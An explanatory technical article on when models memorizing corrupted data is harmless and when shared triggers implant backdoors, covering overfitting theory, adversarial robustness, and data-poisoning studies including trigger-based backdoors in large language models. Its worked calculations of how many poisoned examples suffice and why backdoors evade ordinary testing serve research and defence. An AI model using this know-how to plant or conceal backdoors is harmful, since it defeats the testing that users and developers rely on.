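# When memorizing corrupted training data is harmless and when it implants backdoors

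## What it means to memorize corrupted data

Machine-learning models, including the large language models behind chatbots, learn from examples, and any large collection of examples contains some that are wrong or meaningless. This corruption may be accidental or deliberate, and its effects are hard to predict from its amount. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) filled a fifth of a small language model's training data with random gibberish, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only about 1% on clean text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added 250 documents that joined a trigger phrase to gibberish to the training data of a 13-billion-parameter model. This implanted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when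 the phrase does.

Both experiments used much the same sort of gibberish, tokens picked at random, but the smaller share did more harm. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the larger model's training text, less than a hundred-thousandth of the share that the small model absorbed with little damage. Something other than content and amount must explain the difference.

### Training, loss and labels

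A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Each training example pairs an input with a label, the answer the model is trained to give, such as a photograph with the word "cat" or an email with the verdict "spam". The loss measures how far the model's answer is from the label. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss across the examples. The algorithm doesn't check whether the labels are true, so a wrong label affects the parameters in the same way as a right one.

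Low loss on the training examples therefore doesn't show that a model generalizes, meaning that it does well on new inputs. To test this, developers hold some data back from training and measure the model's error on it.

Language models don't need people to write labels for their training text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The label is the token that actually comes next in the text. If the model gave that token probability p, the loss at that position is −log p. The loss is zero if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, about 0.7 if it gave it a probability of one half, and about 10.8 if it spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. No model can average a loss below 10.8 on new text whose tokens are chosen uniformly at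 random from that vocabulary, because there is no pattern to find.

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, most of it from the public web. Developers then turn the model into an assistant or agent in smaller stages, together called post-training, for instance by training it on good answers and on refusals of harmful requests. Corrupted data can enter during pretraining or post-training, because anyone can publish on the web and companies often gather post-training data from outside contractors.

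### Ignoring, memorizing and learning a rule

A model fits an example when its output matches the label or, for text, when it gives high probability to the tokens that follow. Fitting is easy to observe, but it doesn't show how the model produced the output. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues point out in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that a language model can correctly answer a sum it has never seen, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model memorized it.

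Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a definition that separates the two cases. Train a model on a dataset S and record how often it gives example i its label yᵢ. Then delete that one example, train again, and record the same thing. The difference is the memorization score:

mem(i) = Pr[a model trained on S predicts yᵢ] − Pr[a model trained on S without example i predicts yᵢ]

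The probabilities are over the randomness in training. Feldman counts a label as memorized when its score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. If the model fits a label well but the score is near zero, the other examples were enough for the model to learn that label. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) states that when a model cannot predict a label from the rest of the data, it can fit that label only by memorizing it.

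People often speak of a model "memorizing bad data" when any of three different things may have happened.

The model may have trained on the example without learning to predict it. Ru and colleagues saw something close to this, since the loss on the gibberish fell only very slowly. Limited capacity is one likely reason. Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on random strings, which can only be memorized, and found that storage levels off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 124 million parameters, the size used in the gibberish experiment, holds about 450 million bits. By a rough count, the gibberish came to more than 20 billion bits, so the model could have stored only about a fiftieth of it, even if it stored nothing else.

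Alternatively, the model may have memorized the example in isolation. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the false equation 42+58=137, which a model can reproduce perfectly while still correctly answering that 87+19 is 106. They trained small language models on 40,000 four-digit sums and gave 5% of them wrong answers, with every digit wrong so that partial addition could not help. After training, the models reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and got nearly all new sums right. Memorization had not displaced addition even on the corrupted sums. In about half of these, the first digit of the correct answer could still be read from an intermediate layer of the network, before the last layer replaced it with the memorized digit.

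When a large share of the training data is wrong, memorized errors may not stay isolated from the rule a network has learned. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on clock arithmetic (addition that wraps round after 113) with up to 80% of the labels wrong. At 80%, the networks had learned the rule, but the memorized errors interfered with it, so their raw answers to new problems were poor. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, which removed most of what served to fit the errors, accuracy on new problems was nearly perfect.

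Finally, the model may have learned a rule from the corrupted examples, so that it gives the corrupted response to inputs it has never seen. This can happen only if those examples have something in common. Feldman's score also shows why "memorization" is an awkward word for this. If fifty spam emails carry the same odd mark and the same false label, deleting one changes little, because the model can still learn the label from the other forty-nine. Each email should score near zero, although the fifty together have changed what the model does.

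Feldman argues that accurate learning requires memorizing in isolation when the data contain many rare kinds of case. A learner that has seen only one example of an unusual kind cannot tell whether it is a useful rarity or a mistake, so it does best to memorize it either way. In his worked example, 50,000 samples come from a distribution in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the samples occur only once, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate roughly 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner. The argument does not cover mislabelled examples of a common kind, because the learner can infer the right label from similar examples, and memorizing the wrong one can do harm.

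### Three kinds of corruption

What a model can learn from corrupted examples depends heavily on what the examples have in common. All three kinds of corruption that matter here can affect a spam filter, which learns from messages that users have marked as spam or not spam.

Unstructured corruption consists of errors that have no feature in common, so one error doesn't help predict where the next will occur. Examples include users clicking the wrong button, randomly flipped labels, and random strings of tokens. Researchers use the last two in experiments to simulate accidental errors in real data.

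Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, describe a more deliberate case. A sender marks ordinary spam in a way no reader would notice and gets the messages into the training set with the label "not spam". The filter learns to associate the mark with harmless mail. The sender can then get most marked spam through, while the filter sorts unmarked mail as well as before. This is trigger-linked corruption, in which the corrupted examples share a feature, the trigger, and all train the model to respond to it in the same way.

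Spammers have also tried to corrupt training data without using a secret mark. According to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), some of the most advanced groups regularly reported masses of spam to Gmail as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Because these reports agreed with one another, they pushed the filter's boundary between good and bad mail in the spammers' favour. Such untriggered structured corruption can also arise without a plot, as when many websites copy a false claim from each other.

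These categories describe the data and do not determine what a model learns from it. A model may ignore a single marked email, or memorize it as it would any stray error. Experiments are needed to find how many marked emails it takes for the model to learn the rule.

### Backdoors and the two measures of harm

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears when a trigger is present and stays hidden otherwise. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, note in a glossary for the US standards agency NIST, or users would run into the behaviour and become suspicious. That rarity is also what defeats ordinary testing. Suppose that a share q of the inputs in a test set contains the trigger. Then

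average error = (1 − q) × error on ordinary inputs + q × error on triggered inputs

In a test set of ordinary data, q is zero or close to it, so the last term is negligible however large the error on triggered inputs. If one email in a million carried the mark, a filter that failed on every marked email would lose at most one millionth in average accuracy. More ordinary test data would not help, because testers would need inputs that contain the trigger, which only the attacker knows. Accuracy on the training set does not reveal the backdoor either. Manoj and Blum observe that a backdoored model fits both the poisoned and the clean examples, so its training error is low.

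Assessing harm therefore requires two measures. One is the average error on ordinary inputs, which matters to everyday users and is routinely tracked by developers. The other is the model's behaviour on inputs someone has chosen. For a backdoor, this is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. An attacker who knows the trigger can put it into every message, so q is one for that attacker's inputs.

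A model can do well on one measure and terribly on the other. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attacks that degrade a model across the board usually show up in standard performance metrics, but a good backdoor doesn't change them. In the gibberish experiment, Ru and colleagues reported averages over ordinary text, while in the 250-document experiment, Souly and colleagues compared what their models wrote with and without the trigger. A small rise in average loss suggests that a model still works well in everyday use, but it cannot rule out a backdoor.

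### The random-label experiment and the first backdoors

Research on the two measures began separately, within about a year of each other. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained ordinary image networks on the result without changing any settings. One network that had reached 100% accuracy on the true training labels and about 86% on new photographs also reached 100% on the random labels, but its accuracy on new photographs fell to 9.8%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Training on the random labels took only modestly longer. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95% of about a million random labels spread over 1,000 categories. Networks even fitted images of pure noise.

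The result undermined a standard explanation of why learning works. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reconstructs this classical account, in which a model generalizes because the set of functions it can represent is simple, which keeps training error and test error close together. A simple model could not fit random labels, so its failure would be visible during training. The networks fitted random labels easily, yet the same networks generalized well from true labels. Regularization, which covers various methods of restraining a model from fitting every detail, could not explain this either. Zhang and colleagues found that it often improved test accuracy but that networks generalized without it.

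The experiments showed that networks can memorize random labels, but not that doing so is harmless. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted the whole training set, but their error on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had captured the remaining signal while memorizing the rest.

Before deep learning, attackers already corrupted the training data of systems such as spam filters and intrusion detectors, and most wanted to make the system worse overall. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) instead wanted a network that would pass its user's tests. They played the part of a dishonest firm that a customer pays to train a model. They added images with a small mark and a false label to the training set of a handwritten-digit classifier. Its error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a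 network trained on clean data, but it gave more than 99% of marked digits the label the attackers wanted. The network had not seen these marked digits in training, so memorization of individual images cannot explain the result. Gu and colleagues also found filters in its first layer that detected the mark. A traffic-sign detector behaved similarly. It classified over 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, though with one of the three marks its average accuracy on clean images fell from 90% to 87%.

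In the digit experiments, the attack still worked when marked images made up 10% of the training data, a share that few outsiders could control. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) studies a much weaker attacker, who has no control over training, does not know the model, and cannot see the rest of the training data. Against a face-recognition system with about 600,000 training images, around 50 poisoned images, or one in 12,000, were enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

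## Theory: when fitting random noise leaves predictions intact

The random-label experiment of 2016 left open why a network can memorize wrong labels and still predict well. According to statistics textbooks, interpolation, an exact fit to every training example including the wrong ones, leads to bad predictions. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when the textbooks are wrong, using about the simplest model that can interpolate. They coined the term "benign overfitting" for cases where a model fits all the noise in its training data, yet its error on new data stays close to the best possible.

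### The smallest weights that fit

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an input by a weight and adding the results. Suppose each training label equals the best possible linear prediction plus random noise with variance σ². A model with fewer weights than examples usually can't fit every label, and much of the noise averages out. When there are more weights than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit every label exactly, including the noise. These sets give different predictions on new inputs, so the model's accuracy on them depends on which set the training method picks.

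Bartlett and colleagues studied the minimum-norm interpolator, which is the exact fit whose squared weights have the smallest sum. If X is the table of training inputs, with one row per example, and y is the list of labels, its weights are

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, arrives at the same weights if it starts from zero. The rule tends to spread a correction over many weights. For example, if two features both equal 1 and the label is 10, the weights 10 and 0 fit, and so do 5 and 5. The squared weights add up to 100 in the first case and 50 in the second, so the rule gives 5 and 5.

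### Strong directions, weak directions and effective ranks

Whether this spreading makes noise harmless depends on how much the inputs vary along different directions. A direction is a combination of features, such as the average brightness of a photograph or the difference between two neighbouring pixels. Brightness usually varies much more from one photograph to the next than the difference between neighbouring pixels does. For inputs x with mean zero, the covariance matrix Σ = E[xxᵀ] describes this variation. Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances of the inputs along a set of uncorrelated directions.

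Bartlett and colleagues set aside the k strongest directions and describe the rest with two effective ranks:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

Both r_k and R_k measure how many directions effectively share the remaining variance. If the remaining directions all have equal variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. If one has variance 1 and a hundred others have variance 0.01 each, r_k is 2 and R_k is about 4, although 101 directions remain.

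The theorem counts as strong the first k directions, where k is the smallest number for which r_k reaches a constant multiple of n, the number of training examples. Constants aside, fitting the noise then adds this much to the expected squared error on a new input:

σ² × (k/n + n/R_k)

Bartlett and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds of this form, so the expression gives the size of the damage up to constant factors. The first term is the usual error from estimating k weights from n noisy examples. The second is the error from fitting the remaining noise with the weak directions, and it falls as the number of weak directions grows. If k is not well below n, the noise adds at least a fixed fraction of σ² to the prediction error. The upper bound also has a separate term for errors in learning the true weights, which is small when the total variance divided by the variance of the strongest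 direction is small compared with n.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions with variance 1, and one million weak directions with variance one millionth each. Then k is 10 and R_k is one million, so the bracket is 10/1,000 + 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.010 + 0.001. The model fits all the noise, and its error rises by about 1% of the noise variance. If only 2,000 weak directions share the same total variance, the second term becomes 1,000/2,000, or 0.5, and overfitting is no longer benign.

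The second term comes from a cancellation. Leaving aside the strong directions, suppose one training label is too high by 1. The example has a million weak features, each about 0.001 in size, so their squares add up to about 1. The smallest change that raises the prediction by 1 adds these features to the weights, moving each weight by about 0.001. On the training example, the products of the features and the weight changes are all positive and add up to 1. On a new input with unrelated weak features, the products have random signs and nearly cancel, so the prediction changes by about 0.001. The errors in all 1,000 labels partly cancel in the same way, and together they shift a new prediction by about 0.03, which is a squared error of 0.001.

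Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, supply the missing constants. They compare the interpolator with ridge regression, which accepts some training error in return for smaller weights, and they give ridge regression its best possible setting. The interpolator's test error is then at most

1 / [(1 − k/n)² (1 − n/R_k)]

times as large. In the example above, that factor is 1.02 with a million weak directions and 2.04 with 2,000. The bound starts from an approximate formula for test error that has no fully rigorous proof but agrees closely with experiments on real data.

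Benign overfitting therefore needs many weak directions of similar strength, with a small total variance. These requirements conflict. If the number of directions is infinite and the data distribution stays fixed, Bartlett and colleagues found that the variances must shrink only slightly faster than 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The requirement is much looser in a finite space, where a small amount of equal random variation in every feature can be enough if the features far outnumber the examples.

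### What the theorem takes for granted

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the noise is unrelated to the inputs. It averages to zero at every input, so no feature helps predict whether a label is too high or too low. Without this assumption, the effects of different noisy labels may not cancel.

The second is that error here means average error over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A wrong weight on a low-variance direction adds little to this average because those inputs hardly vary along that direction. The theorem gives no guarantee for an input deliberately chosen to have a large component along it. Such directions are also the best place for a trigger, because clean data do little to constrain their weights.

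The proof also requires the variation along different directions to be statistically independent and free of very large outliers. Bartlett and colleagues point out that this requirement fails even for extremely wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. The theorem therefore offers a possible but unproven explanation for the behavior of deep networks.

### Tempered overfitting in real networks

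Much of the theory of benign overfitting lets the number of features grow with the number of examples. In practice, the size of a photograph stays the same as the collection grows. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) therefore studied what happens on a fixed task as the training set grows without limit. They found that many interpolating methods fall between benign and catastrophic overfitting, and called this tempered overfitting. Zhou and colleagues later worked out which patterns of variance produce each outcome in kernel regression, which is linear regression on a large or infinite set of features computed from the input.

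| Regime | Error on new inputs as the training set grows | How the variances fall, from the strongest direction to the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Approaches the best possible | Barely faster than 1/i |
| Tempered | Levels off above the best possible | Like a power of i, such as 1/i² |
| Catastrophic | Becomes no better than guessing a class, or grows without limit if the model predicts a number | Exponentially |

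A method that copies the label of the nearest training example shows how tempered overfitting works. If 10% of the training labels are wrong, about one new input in ten has a mislabelled nearest neighbour, however large the training set is. In kernel regression with variances that fall like 1/i^α, interpolation gives about α times the error of the best ridge setting when noise is the only remaining source of error. Doubling the training set doesn't change that factor.

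Real networks that fit all their training labels resemble the tempered case. Mallinar and colleagues trained an image network to tell animals from vehicles and flipped various shares of the training labels. Its error on new images rose with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as the training set grew. Networks whose training ended before they fitted the noise came close to benign behaviour. In a similar test on handwritten digits, the same architecture was benign after one pass through the data and tempered after training until it fitted every label.

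The language model trained on 20% gibberish is more like the network that stopped training early. Benign overfitting explains how a model can memorize noise without harm, but the language model was unharmed partly because it memorized so little of it.

Random label errors are therefore not fully benign for networks trained to interpolation on a fixed kind of task, but the linear theory helps explain why the harm stays moderate. Mallinar and colleagues found that for some kernels related to wide networks, the extra squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d as the number of input dimensions d grows.

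### Thresholds for networks and transformers

Theorists have since found both benign and harmful overfitting in small nonlinear models. Most of them use artificial data in which each input has two parts, a signal that depends on the class and random content that does not, like the background of a photograph. A model can fit the training labels by learning the signal or by memorizing the random content of each example. With more examples, the model is more likely to learn the signal, because every example repeats the signal but has new random content.

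*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) gives sufficient conditions for a linear classifier to fit flipped training labels and still predict well on new data. The signal strength these conditions require grows without limit as the share of flipped labels approaches one half, where the labels carry no information.

For two-layer networks, Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, derived a sharp transition. If the classes are of equal size and the random content spreads evenly over d dimensions, the benign case requires

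n × (length of the signal)⁴ / d

to exceed a constant. The labels in this model are all correct, so the "noise" is irrelevant content in the inputs. Xu and Chen observe that the harmful overfitting such theories predict is rare in practice, and they suggest that the theories treat irrelevant content too simply. In real data its pattern differs from class to class. Details that a network memorizes from one odd-looking example may then help it recognize another of the same class, which fits Feldman's argument that rare cases are worth memorizing.

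Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed a two-layer transformer, a simple version of the architecture behind today's language models, in *Understanding Generalization in Transformers*. The model trains on N examples, some with flipped labels. Each input consists of a signal token and a random noise token, and the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the signal's length divided by the noise's typical length. Overfitting is benign if N × SNR² is at least some constant, and harmful if SNR is at most of order 1/√N. Ignoring constants, benign overfitting would need about 100 examples if the signal were one tenth as long as the noise, and about 10,000 if it were one hundredth as long.

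On the benign side, the transformer first learns the signal and then fits the training labels. Its test error approaches the share of flipped labels, which is the lowest possible error when the test labels contain the same noise. On the harmful side, the transformer learns the random tokens instead of the signal. Its training loss still falls towards zero, but its test loss stays above a constant about as large as the loss from guessing.

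The proof requires inputs with at least on the order of N⁴ dimensions, where N is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, that is roughly a trillion dimensions, far more than in any practical transformer. The proof therefore shows that a transformer can overfit benignly in principle, but it gives no usable estimate of how much noise a language model can tolerate.

A small experiment by Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, is consistent with this. They trained a simplified linear transformer that, once trained, classifies an input using 20 labelled examples supplied with it, without changing its weights. With 20% of the labels flipped, the model could reproduce the wrong labels and still classify new inputs well when the signal strength was about 9, but not when it was 1.35.

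### Adversarial inputs near memorized errors

The main objection to calling any of this benign concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets them wrong. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, argue that memorized label noise makes such inputs easier to find. If one photograph in a tight cluster of cat photographs is labelled "dog", a model that has memorized this label answers "dog" for that photograph. The others in the cluster are close to it, so an attacker can get the same answer by altering any of them slightly to be more like it.

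Sanyal and colleagues formalized this picture in a theorem. Suppose the data fall into clusters of radius ρ, each containing a single class, and every label has the same small chance of being wrong. Once the training set is large enough, every cluster is likely to contain a wrong label. For 100 equally common clusters and an error rate of 1%, about 92,000 examples are enough to make the probability 99%. An attacker can then fool any classifier that fits the training data, on any input in the clusters, by changing the input by at most 2ρ. The classifier's ordinary error can still be zero, because it may be right everywhere except at the mislabelled points.

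Their experiments agree with the theory. They built a simple data set by adding random noise to one image of a 0 and one image of a 1, flipped some of the labels, and trained a network until it fitted them all. At one noise level, error on ordinary test images stayed near zero over a range of flip rates, while error on adversarial images jumped. Most of the adversarial images lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class. There were far fewer adversarial images early in training, when the network had fitted the correct labels but not yet the wrong ones. On the full set of handwritten digits, adversarial error also rose much faster than ordinary error as the share of random labels grew.

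Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, found the same weakness in linear regression, including the case that Bartlett and colleagues had shown to be benign. The million tiny weight changes in the worked example cancel on an ordinary input, but an attacker can choose an alteration on which they all add up. If the attacker moves an input by a distance a along the weight vector, the prediction changes by a times the length of that vector. Fitting noise makes the vector long. Its squared length is at least of order

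nσ² / (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)

In the worked example the weak directions have a total variance of 1, so this comes to 1,000σ². An alteration of length 0.1, about 3% of the length of a typical input, adds a squared error of roughly 10σ², while the noise adds only 0.011σ² on ordinary inputs. Spreading the same total variance over more weak directions lowers the ordinary error but doesn't solve the problem, because the length of the weight vector depends on the total variance.

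Hao and Zhang proved that as the training set grows, the excess error on ordinary inputs can vanish while the adversarial error grows without limit, even if the true function is robust. This result depends on noise, because without it the interpolator's weight vector is a projection of the true one and can't be longer. Ridge regression shortens the weight vector, but under some further conditions, any setting that keeps the adversarial error bounded makes the ordinary error many times larger than the interpolator's. Hao and Zhang also extended the vulnerability result to very wide two-layer networks that behave almost linearly during training.

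Adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately altered inputs, is a partial remedy. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the handwritten digits and trained one network normally and another adversarially. The normally trained network fitted every label. The adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels. But several thousand images had received random labels, so it must still have fitted most of them.

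*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proved that adversarial training can give a simplified vision transformer low error on both ordinary and altered images. The main condition is again that N × SNR² exceeds a constant, and the alterations must also be small compared with the signal. Every label in the data is correct, so the result does not answer the objection about memorized errors.

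### Why natural label errors do less damage

How far the objection applies to real data depends on where the errors fall. *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) first drops the assumption of neat single-class clusters. It proves that, for any data confined to a bounded region, enough uniformly random label errors make any interpolating classifier vulnerable on at least a quarter of inputs. For images of handwritten digits, a rough calculation puts the required training set at about 10⁷⁸⁴ examples, but experiments show the effect with 50,000.

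A better proof cannot close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal constructed data for which some classifiers fit exponentially many noisy examples and remain robust, because these classifiers confine each error to a tiny region. So memorizing noise does not by itself make a model vulnerable at realistic sample sizes. Neural networks are probably vulnerable because of how they memorize, with each wrong label affecting a wider neighbourhood than necessary.

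Uniformly random errors are also unusually damaging. In another theorem, Paleka and Sanyal compared them with mislabelled examples that an attacker adds where they do the most harm. With somewhat more training data and alterations twice as large, random errors cause at least half as much adversarial error as the attacker's examples do. Random errors land mostly where data are plentiful, so each one endangers many inputs.

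Human labelling errors tend to differ from uniformly random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit every label in versions of two photograph collections that human annotators had relabelled. About 9% of the labels were wrong in CIFAR10 and about 40% in the finer-grained CIFAR100. In both, the human errors caused less adversarial error than the same share of uniformly random errors. On CIFAR10, the network that had memorized the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

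The mislabelled photographs had unusually high memorization scores, which suggests that annotators erred mostly on atypical images. A wrong label on an atypical image is likely to affect predictions on few other images. Paleka and Sanyal proved that where the errors fall can greatly affect robustness, using data in which half the examples come from a few common types and half from many rare ones. Uniform errors made every interpolating classifier vulnerable on a substantial share of inputs, but when the same number of errors fell only on the rare types, an interpolating classifier could be almost fully robust. This protection does not extend to deliberate mislabelling, because an attacker can choose examples of common types instead.

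## Theory: why a shared trigger turns memorization into a backdoor

Memorized noise does little harm in the linear model because each wrong label moves the weights in a different direction, and on a new input these movements nearly cancel. Corrupted examples that share a trigger all move the trigger's weight, and if they also have the same target response, their effects on that weight add up.

### A worked calculation

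The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. It uses the minimum-norm linear model, which fits every training example with the smallest possible weights. The training set includes k corrupted examples, each with three parts. The first is ordinary content, for which the clean examples determine the weights. The second is a private part of squared length r that overlaps with no other example. The third is a trigger of squared length t that appears in every corrupted example and in no clean one. The model would predict the correct label from the ordinary content alone. The corrupted label differs from the correct one by D, so the private part and the trigger must together shift the prediction by D.

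The model can do this by changing the weights on the private part, which helps with one example, or the weight on the trigger, which helps with all k. Suppose the trigger supplies S of each correction and the private part supplies the rest. The squared size of the weight changes is then

S²/t + k(D − S)²/r

and it is smallest when

S = D × kt/(r + kt)

The model has learned nothing about a new input's private part, but if the input contains the trigger, the model's prediction shifts by S.

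Suppose r is 100 and t is 4, so the trigger is a fifth as long as the private part. A single corrupted example shifts new triggered inputs by only 0.04D, because the model memorizes it almost entirely through the example's private part, as it would any stray error. With 25 examples the shift is 0.5D, and with 100 it is 0.8D.

If the corrections have random signs, their effects on the trigger's weight mostly cancel, and the typical shift is instead about D × t√k/(r + kt). Without a trigger, memorization affects a new input only through chance overlaps between the input's private part and the memorized ones. If private parts point in random directions in a space of d dimensions, this shift is about D × √(k/d). The table uses d = one million.

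| What the corrupted examples share | Typical shift for a new input | With 25 examples | With 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger and the same correction | D × kt/(r + kt) | 0.5D | 0.8D |
| A trigger, but corrections of random sign | D × t√k/(r + kt) | 0.1D | 0.08D |
| Nothing | D × √(k/d) | 0.005D | 0.01D |

A backdoor in this model therefore needs a shared feature that is consistently paired with the same label. If a mark appears on a hundred emails with random labels, the filter learns almost nothing about the mark. A hundred false labels on emails with no common mark have even less effect on how the filter classifies new emails.

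For a classifier, the shift has to be large enough to change the predicted class. Suppose the model predicts −1 for an ordinary spam email, the corrupted label is +1, and the sign of the prediction decides the class. Then D is 2, and the trigger has to shift the prediction by more than 1. This happens when kt exceeds r, so the attacker needs more than r/t corrupted examples, which here means more than 25.

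The calculation also shows why such a backdoor is hard to notice. With 100 examples, the trigger supplies four fifths of every correction, so the model changes the private weights only a fifth as much as it would for isolated errors. On inputs without the trigger, the output shifts by about 0.002D, compared with 0.01D for the same number of unrelated errors. If one corrupted example is left out of training, the other 99 still supply 0.8D of its correction, so its memorization score is close to zero.

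Gradient descent also learns the shared correction faster than isolated errors. It reduces an error shared by all k examples at a rate proportional to r + kt, but an isolated error at a rate proportional to r. With 100 examples, the shared error shrinks five times as fast. If training stops when the model would have fitted only 20% of an isolated error, it has already fitted 67% of the shared correction, and the trigger shifts new predictions by 0.54D. A model that barely memorizes random errors, like the one trained on gibberish, could therefore still learn a backdoor.

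*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) analyses a closely related regression model. Unlike independent random errors, the same trigger added to many rows of the data table changes the table by a low-rank matrix, meaning that a few directions account for the whole change.

### When the number of clean examples matters

These formulas don't depend on the number of clean examples. In this model, 26 corrupted examples are enough to change the answer whether the training set has a thousand examples or a billion, which resembles the near-constant poison count that Souly and colleagues found in language models. But the calculation assumes that clean examples never vary along the trigger's direction. If they did, they would help determine the trigger's weight.

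Suppose instead that n clean examples vary along that direction with variance λ, and that they have private parts of the same length as the corrupted ones. A large weight on the trigger would now disturb the clean predictions, and the model would have to correct each of them through its private part. The shift becomes

D × kt/(r + kt + nλ)

and the attacker needs more than (r + nλ)/t examples. With one million clean examples and a variance of 0.0001, the threshold rises from 25 to 50. With a variance of 0.01, it rises to 2,525. When nλ is much larger than r, the condition is approximately k/n > λ/t, so success depends on the poisoning rate. When nλ is much smaller than r, it depends on the poison count. A trigger that clean data never contain falls in the second case however large the training set is.

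Clean examples can also help a backdoor form. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on a few poisoned examples alone sometimes fails to implant a backdoor, but mixing them with clean examples of the same task and format implants it reliably. They found this in language models trained towards misaligned behaviour and in an image classifier. They suggest that poisoned examples alone are ambiguous because they share features besides the trigger. Clean examples resolve the ambiguity because they have those other features without the planted response.

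The linear model can reproduce this effect. Suppose the 100 corrupted examples also share a format, with squared length 36, and there are no clean examples. Training then puts most of the correction on the format, which shifts every input in that format by 0.88D. Adding the trigger contributes only another 0.10D, so the model gives the corrupted response almost regardless of the trigger. Clean examples in the same format force the format's weight back to zero, and the trigger's contribution rises to 0.8D. The number of clean examples therefore stops mattering only once there are enough of them to determine the weights on ordinary content.

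The model makes other simplifications that matter. The private parts of real examples overlap, a real trigger may resemble ordinary content, and a neural network learns its features instead of having them fixed in advance. More general theories relax some of these assumptions and address which learning problems allow a backdoor at all.

### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum answered that question with a quantity they call memorization capacity. It measures how much a class of models can memorize about inputs that never occur in clean data, without changing any answer on inputs that do occur there.

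Let H be the set of classifiers from which the learner can choose, h* the correct classifier, and P the distribution of clean inputs. The memorization capacity is the largest number m for which there are m separate, nonempty sets of inputs X₁, …, X_m with the following property. For every way of assigning a label bᵢ, either −1 or +1, to each set, H contains a classifier h such that

h(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and Pr[h(x) = h*(x)] = 1 for x drawn from P

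In the spam example, X₁ could be the set of all spam emails that carry the secret mark. If one classifier in H lets all of these emails through, another blocks them all, and both classify ordinary mail correctly, the capacity is at least one. For a backdoor, a set counts only if the attacker can produce it by adding a permitted trigger that doesn't change an input's true class.

Manoj and Blum proved that a capacity of at least one is sufficient for a backdoor. In that case H contains a classifier that is right on clean inputs and gives the attacker's label to triggered ones. It makes no errors on the poisoned training set, so a learner that minimizes training error must also end up with a classifier that makes none. The learner might pick a different one, for instance one that merely memorizes the poisoned examples. But a classifier that fails on more than a share ε of triggered inputs would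 probably also get at least one poisoned training example wrong if there were many of them. The required number is of order

[VC(H) + log(1/δ)]/ε

where δ is the permitted chance of failure and VC(H), the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way. The guarantee holds for any number of clean examples. With a capacity of m, an attacker can plant m backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

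A nonzero capacity is also necessary for an attack to reach any desired accuracy on both clean and triggered inputs. If triggered inputs made up some fixed share of clean data, the attacker's false label would cause errors on clean data, and the attack could not reach every desired accuracy. Triggered inputs must therefore have probability zero in clean data. The correct and backdoored classifiers give these inputs different labels but are both right on clean inputs, so the capacity is at least one.

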